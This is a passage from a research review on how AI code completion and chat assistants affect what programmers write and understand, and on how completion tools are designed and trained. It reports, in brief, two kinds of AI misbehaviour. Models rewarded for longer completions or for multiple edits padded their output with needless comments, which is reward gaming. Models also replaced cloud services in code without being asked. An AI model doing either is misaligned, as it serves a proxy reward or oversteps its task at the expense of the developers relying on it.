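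*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that AI tools work better with popular languages and frameworks, which gives programmers another reason to choose them and can make them more popular still. However, the study could not separate the effect of AI from the advantages that popular technologies already had. Models can also influence code more directly. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that models sometimes replaced one cloud service with another in existing code without being asked.

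Programmers who use AI don't seem to use fewer libraries. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions, applied it to the work of 200,000 developers on GitHub, and compared each developer's work at different times. Using AI for 30% of functions was associated with 2.2% more libraries that were new to the developer and 3.5% more combinations of libraries. A model can broaden a developer's range by suggesting a famous library they have never used, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Daniotti and colleagues also found more combinations that were new to everyone. Developers may also turn to AI after deciding to try something unfamiliar, which the study was not designed to rule out.

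### How existing code limits the model's preferences

Most suggestions appear in programs that already use particular names, libraries and conventions. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They asked four recent models, working as coding agents, to add a feature to a small web program. Six details of the code could each be written in two equally correct ways. For example, the program could return a task's ID as a number (`1`) or as text (`"1"`).

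When the team removed all relevant examples from the program, the four models had the same preference on all six details. When the existing code consistently did the opposite, the models followed it in 359 of 360 trials. Nearby code mattered most. Three examples in files dealing with the same kind of data led to the new version in 96% of trials, compared with 4% for three examples in a parallel part of the program. The team had instructed the agents to follow the existing code's conventions, so the results don't show what they would have done without that instruction. Completion tools may behave similarly, because their prompts consist largely of nearby code.

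If suggestions follow the surrounding code, a suggestion in an established file will mostly continue the existing style, and its influence should be small. A new file has no style to continue, so different programmers who ask for similar code will tend to get the same defaults. Later suggestions then follow those defaults. By the tenth file, a programmer who presses Tab may see only the project's own style, even though it came from a model's suggestions in the first file.

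Programmers can also anchor on the first suggestion they see, so that it influences their later judgements. Barke and colleagues saw signs of this when Copilot offered several alternatives.

### Whether other developers can work with the code

Some effects of AI suggestions would matter more than others, such as making code harder for other developers to change. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 39 developers added a feature to a Java recipe website with AI, mostly using Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and 37 did so without AI. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned each of 75 other developers one of these solutions to extend without AI.

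| Result of the second phase | Code first written with AI (40 developers) | Code first written without AI (35 developers) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to extend the code | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | Cliff's δ = −0.08, p = 0.56 |
| Average code quality, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | d = 0.28, p = 0.24 |
| Median share of code covered by tests | 70% | 70% | Cliff's δ = 0.09, p = 0.49 |
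| Average felt productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | d = −0.21, p = 0.37 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Cliff's δ is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the first group has a higher value than one of the second, minus the probability of the reverse, so −0.08 is close to no difference. Individual times ranged from under half an hour to 13 hours, so the 37-minute gap between the medians is weak evidence of a real difference. The data are compatible with AI-assisted code being 90 minutes faster to extend or 38 minutes slower. The study found no sign of harm, but it could easily have missed moderate harm.

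Borg and colleagues randomly assigned who extended which solution, but they gave the AI condition to volunteers who preferred working that way, so the code may differ because of the people as well as the tools. Only a third of those assigned to the second phase finished it, which could also have affected the results.

Solutions written with AI differed in form from those written without it. Of the developers with AI, 79% added comments, compared with 54% of those without. Four developers with AI added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without it added more than 660. Developers with AI also tended to write fewer small methods. When other developers extended the AI-assisted code, 18% of the results gained an overly complicated condition, compared with 3% for code written without AI. Even so, the AI-assisted code was not measurably slower to extend.

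### What suggestions do to prose

Researchers have studied how suggestions affect content more directly in ordinary writing. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people each write captions for 12 photographs on a touchscreen keyboard. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of the photographs, showed none for another four, and showed suggestions for the last four only when the model's confidence was high.

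The team called a word predictable if it would have been among the three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. To compare the captions fairly, they applied this test even to those written with the suggestions hidden. When people saw suggestions, they wrote shorter captions with fewer unpredictable words. For a photograph of a baseball player, for example, they were more likely to write "man" rather than "hitter". The suggestions were single words, much like the entries in an ordinary completion list, but they often appeared before the writer had begun the next word, so they could influence the choice of word as well as save typing.

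Longer suggestions can also affect opinions. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some saw suggested continuations at the cursor from an assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model. These suggestions always supported the same side. They influenced both the opinions people expressed and those they reported afterwards, often without their noticing.

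*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens, using 1,291 of these writing sessions, 462 of them without AI, and interviews with 19 other people who had just used a similar assistant. Suggestions often appeared while writers were still thinking, and the writers switched from looking for ideas to judging whether they agreed with the one on the screen. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". The writers still felt in control because they could reject or change anything.

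In the logged sessions, people who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the team accounted for the suggested text they had accepted. A topic can also appear in the suggestions because the writer has already raised it, so this correlation probably overstates the suggestions' influence. This problem doesn't affect the original experiment's main result, because the researchers chose which side the assistant would take.

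### What carries over to code

Unlike an essay, which can argue either side of a question, a program has to work. A compiler rejects code that mixes incompatible types, and tests catch wrong results in the cases they cover. If a function has to sort a list and good tests define the correct order exactly, a suggestion can influence the names, the comments and perhaps the method, but not the results. Colleagues also review the code, and users complain when it fails.

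These constraints don't affect choices that nobody has specified. Compilers accept both short and long names, and tests written for three orders don't check the tenth. One of the essay writers accepted suggestions because they "didn't contradict what I was going to say", and a programmer could accept the discount in `customer_total` for the same reason. Being able to delete suggestions later doesn't guarantee that they won't change what programmers write, since the essay writers could delete them too and their texts still changed.

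The effect on people's opinions is harder to apply to programming. A programmer who has accepted hundreds of long, descriptive names may come to prefer them and keep using them without AI. The changes that Xu and colleagues found on GitHub are consistent with this, but they would look the same if programmers' tastes hadn't changed and models had written more of the code.

The method Arnold and colleagues used for captions could test the third condition more directly. An editor could hide its suggestions at random moments, record what the model would have proposed and compare this with what the programmer types. If the two usually agreed on everything that affects the program's behaviour, the suggestions would mostly be saving keystrokes. If programmers rarely added a discount without a suggestion, but often kept one when the editor proposed it, the suggestion would have changed the program.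 The studies of code described here could not make this comparison because they compared finished programs or counted events in the editor.

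## How well do programmers understand code that AI helped them write?

The fourth condition is that the programmer understands the accepted code. This still matters once the code is in use, for example when a customer disputes a bill or the shop changes its prices.

Understanding code can mean being able to follow it, remembering it, or having learned from it. A programmer who can follow the ten-line version of `customer_total` can work out what a customer with twelve orders will pay. One who remembers it can say a week later, without opening the file, that it contains a discount. One who has learned from it can use the same techniques in other code and knows, for example, how Python's `round` treats exact halves. People can have one of these without the others. An experienced developer may forget the function overnight but need only a minute to follow it again, and a student may be able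 to recite it but not write another like it.

The argument from tab completion mainly requires that programmers can understand the code when they read it, since someone who has to answer for code can usually look at it. Memory and skill still matter because they affect how quickly programmers can work out what the code does, and whether they will be able to do so in future. Researchers have recently tested understanding, memory and skill, mostly with chat assistants. One experiment used a coding agent, and none tested AI completion separately.

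### Finding bugs in familiar code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compares how well programmers understand code they wrote by hand, code they built with a chat model and code they had never seen. Researchers at the University of Rostock gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks: removing the line break at the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant solved one task by hand and one with the chat model, and only read the description of the third. They did not know that they would then be tested on their understanding of the code.

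The researchers then planted small bugs, such as a minus in place of a plus, in each participant's two programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had to find the bugs by reading the code, without AI or any other help.

| | Written by hand | Built with the chat model | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
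| Estimated time per bug found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Found bugs that participants put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

The estimated times adjust for differences between tasks and between participants. By this measure, people understood the code they had built with the model much better than unseen code and somewhat less well than their own. The difference between the code built with the model and their own code was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

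Using the model cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to about 14 and a half, but participants spent half a minute longer searching for bugs and missed more of them.

The test favours people with a good memory. A planted bug is a change to code that the participant has already seen working, so someone who remembers typing `total += order.amount` will notice `total -= order.amount` without working out what the function does. Memory would not reveal the unwanted discount in `customer_total`, because the discount was there from the start. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have partly measured recall.

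Participants who kept more of the model's lines and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find each bug. Ten participants admitted to checking the model's code only superficially, including one who said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Five thought that their own mistakes while programming had taught them where to look for bugs.

### Copilot in the editor

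*More Code, Less Understanding?*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, reports the experiment that comes closest to testing AI code completion. The 69 participants were students, researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did one programming task with AI and another without, and had up to 75 minutes per task. For the AI task, Copilot was running in VS Code, but participants could also use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. The researchers didn't log which tools people used, so they can't separate the effect of accepting completions with Tab from that of asking a chat assistant.

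After each task, a language model generated questions about the participant's own program, such as where the program calculated the total duration of a game. The researchers discarded trivial and unclear questions and graded the answers themselves. Participants could look at their code while answering but could not use AI or the web.

The median participant answered 87.5% of the questions correctly after working with AI and 100% after working without it. In a statistical model that adjusted for the task, the participant's experience and program length, AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points. The median score for completing the task was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without it.

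The loss of understanding varied greatly between tasks. Undergraduates scored nearly the same with AI as without it, averaging 82% and 85% correct answers. Master's students who had to write a set of tests from scratch averaged 55% with AI and 93% without. AI had also helped most with this task, and Martin-Lopez and colleagues think that the more of the work the AI did, the less the students understood. But this comparison included only 12 students, divided between the two conditions.

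Programmers can also work faster without understanding the code any less. *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* (2025) examined 15 people changing an unfamiliar program with GitHub Copilot, which offers both completion and chat. Oertel and colleagues report that participants did better on the tasks with Copilot but understood the program no better, and that those who checked its output often tended to understand more.

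### When an agent writes the code

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students had 50 minutes to build a website for a game similar to tic-tac-toe, on a five-by-five board. Half used a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that could not see their code and provided only explanations and a few lines of generic code at a time, so they had to write most of the program themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1. No group worked without AI, so the experiment compared more AI help with less.

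The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own program, seeing only the excerpts in the questions.

| What the student had to do | Correct, agent users | Correct, chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Select the names that occur in their program | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Pick their own code from two versions that do the same thing | 59.3% | 96.0% |
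| Identify the purpose of an excerpt | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| Predict what a change to an excerpt would do | 74.1% | 75.0% |

When choosing between two versions, the agent users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, so they could barely recognise their own code. They were also much worse at identifying what an excerpt was for, but just as good at predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that working with an agent still teaches people how the website behaves.

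Next, the students had 20 minutes to extend their programs. They had to add a new way to win, colour the symbols and create a reset button, and everyone now had only the limited chatbot. The agent users started with better programs but did not do significantly better. The researchers estimated how this came about, on a scale where 1 means that the extended program met every requirement:

0.177 (better starting program) − 0.204 (poorer comprehension) + 0.065 (other effects) = 0.038

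The agent's head start added about 18 percentage points, and weaker comprehension subtracted about 20. This calculation assumes that comprehension caused success in the second task. The researchers randomly assigned the tools but not how well each student understood the code, so the two middle steps are based on correlations.

Students who translated the requirements into technical instructions for the agent averaged 74% on the comprehension questions, while those who copied the requirements averaged 65%. Students could tell that they understood less, but they still preferred the agent. One explained, "I didn't have to think at all."

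### Remembering the code two days later

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of New South Wales that tested how much students remembered of their work. The analysis included 55 undergraduates, nearly all with a year or less of experience in C. They had half an hour to complete three C functions. One group could use ChatGPT in a window beside the code, and the other could search the web with Google's AI features switched off.

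Afterwards, students answered ten open questions without access to their code, some about general programming ideas and others about details of their own solutions. They answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks, from 0 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Average time on the tasks | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |
| Recall score immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
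| Recall score after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Students who accurately recalled a line of their code immediately | 48% | 85% |
| Students who did so after 48 hours | 45% | 65% |
| Students who could not recall any line after 48 hours | 41% | 4% |
| Share of the submitted code that students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

Both groups' overall scores fell very little over two days, and the researchers found no significant difference in how much the groups forgot. Their scores already differed by the end of the session. However, the first quiz may have helped both groups remember the answers for the second, because answering questions is a form of practice.

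The ChatGPT group spent about a third less time on the tasks, which could explain some of the difference. Bergh and Vassar chose not to adjust for time, since saving time is part of what the tool does. Their results show how ChatGPT affected what students remembered, but not whether a model's code is harder to remember than code a student has worked on for equally long.

People generally agree about who wrote tab-completed code, but evidently not about who wrote code from a chat window, since the students themselves claimed less than half of that code as their own.

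### Learning a new library

Programmers often learn something new because a task requires it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this kind of learning in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial for the AI company Anthropic. The 52 participants, mostly freelance or professional developers, used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones.

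Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half could also use a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write complete solutions to both tasks. All participants then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading Trio code and finding errors in it.

The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The difference was statistically significant (d = 0.74, p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin also describe the gap as 17%, but they report it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15%. The group with AI was not significantly faster on average, although all 26 finished the second task, while four of the 26 without AI did not.

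The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Developers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and more of their errors involved how the Trio library works. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors unaided taught the developers how Trio behaves.

They also watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant:

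| How developers used the assistant | Developers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two at first, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
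| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Developers who asked the AI for explanations or about concepts scored at least 65% on average, about the same as those who had no AI, so they probably learned about as much as they would have without it. The unusually high 86% comes from only two people. Developers also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in learning Trio from the start.

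Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it took longer but made no notable difference to quiz scores. If retyping code by hand teaches a programmer nothing extra, then saving those keystrokes with the Tab key is probably not what harms learning. The result also suggests that the beginners who copied Copilot's suggestions character by character gained little from doing so.

### Reading code with an AI assistant

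AI can also explain code, which might make up for some of the understanding programmers lose by not writing it. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 computer science students at Colorado State University. Each student read six short Java programs written by the researchers, three with the chat assistant Gemini and three without, and answered four questions about each. While answering, students could still see the code but could not use Gemini.

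To measure mental load, the researchers attached a small motor to each student's arm or shoulder. The motor vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button each time. People respond more slowly when their main task takes more of their attention, and researchers have long used this method to study distraction in drivers.

Students' reaction times were 11.2% longer overall with Gemini, 12.7% longer while they read the code and 6.9% longer during the questions that followed. The researchers excluded the moments when students were typing to Gemini, because typing would interfere with pressing the button. Yet students did not rate the tasks as significantly more demanding or difficult with Gemini. Their comprehension was no better, as they averaged 3.22 correct answers out of four with Gemini and 3.23 without.

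White and colleagues conclude that students didn't notice the extra load. With only 20 participants, the ratings could also have missed a modest difference. A careful reader should compare an explanation with the code, which takes attention, so the extra load isn't necessarily bad. The quiz was also too easy to show much benefit, because students answered all four questions correctly in about half of the tasks.

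Most students used Gemini's explanation as a guide while reading the code. Some read the code first and used Gemini only to confirm their interpretation. About a quarter read the explanation instead of the code, and one of them felt they had missed important information as a result.

Ghost text comes without an explanation, which may be a problem for beginners. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how well students in a first programming course understood code from language models. The students' main obstacles were an unfamiliar coding style, a lack of programming experience and overconfidence that the code was correct.

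### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different things, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, understanding fell less when people could look at the code.

| Study | AI tool | Code visible during the test | Advantage of working with less or no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | Coding agent, compared with a limited chatbot | Excerpts only | 17 percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of question |
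| Shen and Tamkin | Chat | The quiz was about the library, not the participant's program | 17 points |
| Bergh and Vassar | Chat | No | 12 points at once, 13 after 48 hours |
| Oertel and colleagues | Chat | Yes | 8.5 points |
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | Copilot and any other AI tool | Yes | 6 points |
| White and colleagues | Chat, used only for reading | Yes | None |

This is what one would expect if AI mainly weakens people's memory of their code, since they can make up for that by reading it. In the experiment by Martin-Lopez and colleagues, participants who had used AI switched between the questions and their code an average of 87 times, compared with 34 for those who hadn't. A programmer who has to explain a bill to a customer can also open the file, so the smaller losses are probably more relevant to the fourth condition than the larger ones, at least for people who can read code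 well.

Participants' skill made a large difference to how well they understood their code. In the Rostock experiment, people who rated their programming one point higher on a five-point scale needed about 37% less time per bug. The difference between coding methods was smaller, with participants needing 22% less time per bug for code they had written by hand than for code they had built with the model. Balepur and colleagues found that students with more prior knowledge understood their programs better in both groups. But among agent users, prior knowledge did not predict the quality of the first program, so a teacher or manager could not have told from the finished work who understood it.

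People also remember less when they don't expect to need the information. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 people, in which participants could rely on an external aid instead of their memory. Those who relied on it more did better on the task but worse on a surprise memory test. When participants knew about the test in advance, the loss almost disappeared, even if they had to use the aid. The programmers in Rostock and most of the students who built the game didn't expect questions about their code. A developer who will maintain a program for years has more reason to pay attention, though a deadline may leave little time for it.

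Average scores can also hide opposite effects. Among 21 participants, Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between people with and without AI. But those who let the AI direct their work did well only while they had it, and struggled when they had to understand code or apply what they had learned to a new task.

No participant in these experiments returned after more than two days, which is short compared with how long programs stay in use. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier study in which beginners learned Python with or without AI-generated code. It found no significant difference in what they retained, either immediately or a week later. Memory loss is therefore not inevitable, but no one has shown how it develops over months of ordinary work.

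### Reasons to expect more or less understanding with AI completion

Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with completion or an agent than with chat. Writing a request makes programmers think about the task, and some participants spent several minutes on a single request. Ghost text appears without a request. It also doesn't answer questions, and in all three approaches that preserved learning, developers asked for explanations or asked about concepts. A programmer can still ask about a suggestion in a chat window, but has to decide to do so.

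But AI completion often supplies a small part of a program that the programmer is designing and writing. Someone who has typed the loop in `customer_total` and accepts `total += order.amount` has little left to understand. In the Rostock experiment, participants found bugs faster when less of the final code came from the model. Seven of them said they had begun to request smaller pieces of code to understand it better, and a single-line completion is already small.

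Accepting the full ten lines is more like pasting an answer from a chat assistant. The programmer may know what the function is for without having chosen its rules, and may not have worked through the mistakes from which other participants learned how their code behaved. The length of a suggestion and what the programmer already intended to write therefore probably matter more than whether the code appeared as ghost text or in a chat window.

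Better models could change the results in either direction. Oertel and colleagues point out that programmers may engage less with a more capable model's code because it needs fewer corrections, but that the code may also be closer to what they expected and therefore easier to understand.

It is also unclear how programmers using ordinary completion would do on the same tests. If ordinary completion also weakens memory, as Petzold believed, then some loss with AI completion would not be enough to distinguish the two.

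### An experiment that would test it directly

A direct test would randomly assign developers to ordinary completion, AI completion limited to one line, or AI completion of whole blocks. The same model would produce both kinds of AI suggestion, and nobody would have access to chat or an agent. Researchers would need to record participants' screens, because in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

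Developers would write down their plan before starting some of the tasks, to test whether planning first protects understanding. Other tasks would require an unfamiliar library. The editor would record whether the developer typed or accepted each line and how long they spent on it. Researchers could then compare typed and accepted lines within the same program, controlling for time spent.

The tests should separate the three meanings of understanding. Right after the task, developers would read their code and predict its results in unusual cases, such as a customer's tenth order. They would then change one of its rules. A week later, they would describe the program without seeing it. Half of them should skip the first test, so that it doesn't serve as practice for this one. Finally, everyone would solve a related problem without AI, to show what they had learned.

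This would take more people than most of the existing experiments had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups at the usual significance level, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

n ≈ 16 / d²

To detect an effect as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found (d = 0.74), a study with three groups would need about 29 developers in each. For an effect half as large, which is plausible for shorter suggestions, it would need about 117 per group, or some 350 in total. Having each developer work under all three conditions would reduce the number, as long as using one tool didn't affect how they worked with the next.

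## Can a completion tool be designed to keep the programmer in charge?

Programmers decide which suggestions to accept, but the makers of a completion tool decide when a suggestion appears, how long it can be, whether the programmer can accept only part of it, and how much effort accepting it takes. These choices affect all four conditions. For example, a tool that waits until the programmer has typed half a line gives them more chance to form an intent before seeing a suggestion than one that fills in a whole function after its first line.

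Most published work is about when to show a suggestion. Tool makers have become good at holding back suggestions that programmers would reject. This spares programmers interruptions, but it doesn't necessarily help them reject the suggestions they should.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

Even a rejected suggestion costs time, because the programmer has to read it. Many tools show text whenever the model is confident enough. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, point out that this ignores the effort of switching from typing to reading and the time needed to decide. A simple rule can include these costs. Let p be the chance that the programmer accepts the suggestion, s the seconds saved by accepting it and r the seconds spent reading it. Showing it saves time on average if:

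p × s > r

If accepting a suggestion saves 8 seconds and reading it takes 2, the tool should show it when the chance of acceptance is above 2/8, or 25%.

This assumes that accepted suggestions are always right. If a share e of them are wrong, and each takes c seconds to repair, the rule becomes:

p × (s − e × c) > r

If a suggestion has a 10% chance of containing a mistake that takes 60 seconds to repair, the expected saving per acceptance falls from 8 seconds to 8 − 0.1 × 60 = 2 seconds. Reading the suggestion also takes 2 seconds, so showing it loses time on average unless the programmer is certain to accept it. If programmers accept half of such suggestions, the tool's 50% acceptance rate would look excellent, even though they lose an average of one second on each suggestion shown.

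Reading suggestions more slowly can save time overall. If programmers spent 3 seconds reading each suggestion instead of 2, and only 2% of the suggestions they accepted were wrong, the saving per acceptance would rise to 6.8 seconds, and suggestions with a chance of acceptance above 44% would be worth showing.

These numbers are invented, and the rule counts only time, not what the programmer understands afterwards. A tool can easily record acceptances but not mistakes, which may surface weeks later or never. A company could estimate the error rate by inserting deliberate mistakes as attention checks, but few customers would want those in their code.

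### Predicting what the programmer will accept

JetBrains estimates the chance of acceptance with two small models, described in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*. A trigger model decides whether to request a suggestion from the language model, and a filter model decides whether to show the result. The trigger uses 120 facts available at that moment, such as the programmer's typing speed. The filter also uses a few hundred facts about the code sent to the language model, how that model ran and what it produced. Both learn from past suggestions, with accepted ones as positive examples and rejected or ignored ones as negative.

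The team tested the models on real users. Each row of the table compares users who had the model with users who did not.

| Model and language | Users | Acceptance rate | Cancel rate | Share of code inserted by completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, Java | 278 | +46.5% | −36.7% | −9.6%* |
| Filter, Python | 205 | +32.9% | −15.5%* | −14.0%* |
| Filter, Kotlin | 157 | +47.6% | −35.0%* | −13.9%* |
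| Trigger, Kotlin | 3,511 | +2.7% | −4.5% | −2.4% |

\* Not statistically significant.

The cancel rate is the share of displayed suggestions that users actively dismissed, for example by pressing Escape or moving the cursor. The filter raised the acceptance rate by a third to a half, but the tool may also have written less of the code. A company that wants its tool to write as much as possible would see this as a drawback, but it could help a programmer who wants to stay in charge, particularly if the suggestions it hid were doubtful.

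The trigger blocked about 20% of requests, but the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%, because users changed their behaviour in ways that created more opportunities for completion. Old records can therefore only roughly predict what a filter will do once it is running.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared accepted and rejected suggestions in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, using some 66,000 records from 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had accepted more in the previous week and who had longer pauses between suggestions. Acceptance was also higher in projects where other suggestions had often been accepted, and when there was less code before the cursor. Older versions of the editor had higher acceptance too. The company thinks this is because its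 model had become less suited to newer software libraries.

Nothing the researchers measured about the suggestion itself, including its length and its similarity to the code above, made a notable difference. They explain that matching the developer's intent matters most, and the tool can't observe that intent.

The team then trained a small neural network on 12 of these features, using the earliest 80% of the records, and tested it on the rest. It predicted the developer's decision correctly 97.3% of the time, but always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time, because developers accepted only about 10% of the suggestions in the test data. Still, the network correctly classified 86% of the accepted suggestions and 98.5% of the rejected ones. The company's existing filter was right only 57% of the time. Leaving out the editor version lowered the network's accuracy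 by 7.4 percentage points, and leaving out the developer's past acceptance rate lowered it by 6.5.

The network relies heavily on who is looking at the suggestion and hardly at all on the code. That works for predicting a keypress, but it could leave the least careful programmers with the most to check. In the invented example from earlier, programmer A accepts 30% of bad suggestions and programmer B accepts 8%. A tool that predicted both rates perfectly and used the 25% threshold would show bad suggestions to A and hide them from B.

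GitHub is exploring next-edit suggestions that become more aggressive or more restrained depending on how each developer responds. This would suit users, who disagree about how eager the tool should be. But in the experiment by Hutchison and colleagues, the students who accepted the largest share of suggestions also tended to fail the most attention checks. A tool that adapts only to acceptance rates would show such users even more suggestions.

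### Training the model on users' responses

A company can also train the language model itself to stay silent when it would probably be wrong about what the programmer wants. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor does this with reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is then:

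0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The rewards match the earlier example with its times divided by 8. Accepting saves 8 − 2 = 6 seconds, which becomes 0.75, and rejecting loses 2 seconds, which becomes −0.25. On that scale, an accepted suggestion that is wrong and takes a minute to repair should earn −6.75, but the simplified reward gives it 0.75 as soon as the programmer presses Tab.

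Cursor's actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on jumps to other parts of the code. The company releases a new version of the model to users, collects their responses and trains on them. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If it had about as many opportunities to make suggestions as before, users accepted roughly the same number (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and most of the suggestions they no longer saw were ones they would have rejected. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor has since extended this kind of training to a larger model.

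GitHub saw a similar pattern with next-edit suggestions. After users complained of too many suggestions, it added training examples in which the right answer was to suggest nothing. The May 2025 model showed 18.8% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 23.2% higher acceptance rate. In November, suggestions shown fell by 24.5% and the acceptance rate rose by 26.5%. As with Cursor, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. A tool can evidently interrupt much less and still offer the suggestions users want.

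GitHub's models learn from users less directly than Cursor's. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, another language model grades each practice suggestion on 14 criteria, including whether it is correct and necessary. The Microsoft teams revised the grader's instructions over 24 rounds so that its grades would better match users' recorded acceptances and dismissals. Such a grader can penalise a mistake that a hurried user would accept, but it may reproduce more of users' oversights as it follows their decisions more closely.

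Models can also earn rewards in ways their developers didn't intend. GitHub found that an early version trained to write longer completions added too many comments. When the Microsoft teams gave a bonus for proposing several edits at once, some models added trivial comments. Both groups changed the reward.

Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, train a completion model for the Chinese technology company Tencent on the code that programmers ended up keeping. Their system records the text before and after the cursor when a suggestion is due. Once the programmer moves on, the system uses the code between those two pieces of text as the correct answer for training. Another language model shortens that code to a piece that a person could check in seconds. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

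This corrects a weakness of training on acceptance, because a suggestion that the programmer accepts and then rewrites no longer counts as a success. But Dong and colleagues assume that programmers correct flawed suggestions because they are responsible for the result. The experiments on checking show that they often don't. If a programmer overlooked the discount in `customer_total` and moved on to another file, the system would record the code as what the programmer wanted, and the next model would be more likely to suggest it.

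### Shorter suggestions and partial acceptance

Limiting the length of suggestions is the most obvious way to make AI completion more like ordinary completion. The company that Jiang and colleagues studied let its developers set a maximum number of lines and characters.

Current training can reduce the programmer's control. When the Microsoft teams first tried to replace their separate completion model, users accepted and kept 19% fewer characters. The teams suspected that some suggestions were too short, so they added another grader to reject incomplete ones, such as the first line of a function without its body. The final model's responses were about 21% longer than those of the earlier model, which had not been trained for completion. A complete function saves more typing, but it also leaves the programmer fewer decisions to make.

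Keeping suggestions short doesn't ensure that programmers check them either, since students using Clover accepted single lines that were wrong. Some participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study even found a line harder to judge before the rest of the function appeared.

Partial acceptance avoids this problem by letting the programmer see the whole suggestion but accept only the next word or line. In the ten-line version of `customer_total`, a programmer who accepts line by line gets the description, then `total = 0` and then `count = 0`. Adding up prices doesn't require a count, so this is a natural place to stop and look, which the programmer would skip by accepting all ten lines with one press of Tab.

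Partial acceptance only works from the start of a suggestion, however. A programmer who wants the loop but not the discount has to stop accepting at the unwanted line and continue typing, or hope that the next suggestion leaves it out. Programmers can also accept every line in turn without reading any of them. None of the experiments described so far compared partial with full acceptance, so it isn't known whether partial acceptance helps people catch mistakes.

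The Microsoft teams say that Copilot's gradual display of long suggestions lets developers inspect them as they grow. When they switched this off in a randomised test, users accepted 10% fewer suggestions but kept about as many characters. In another test, they stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing in a different form, and users dismissed 22% fewer suggestions, with no significant change in how many they accepted. Neither test measured whether people accepted better code.

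### Making acceptance take more effort

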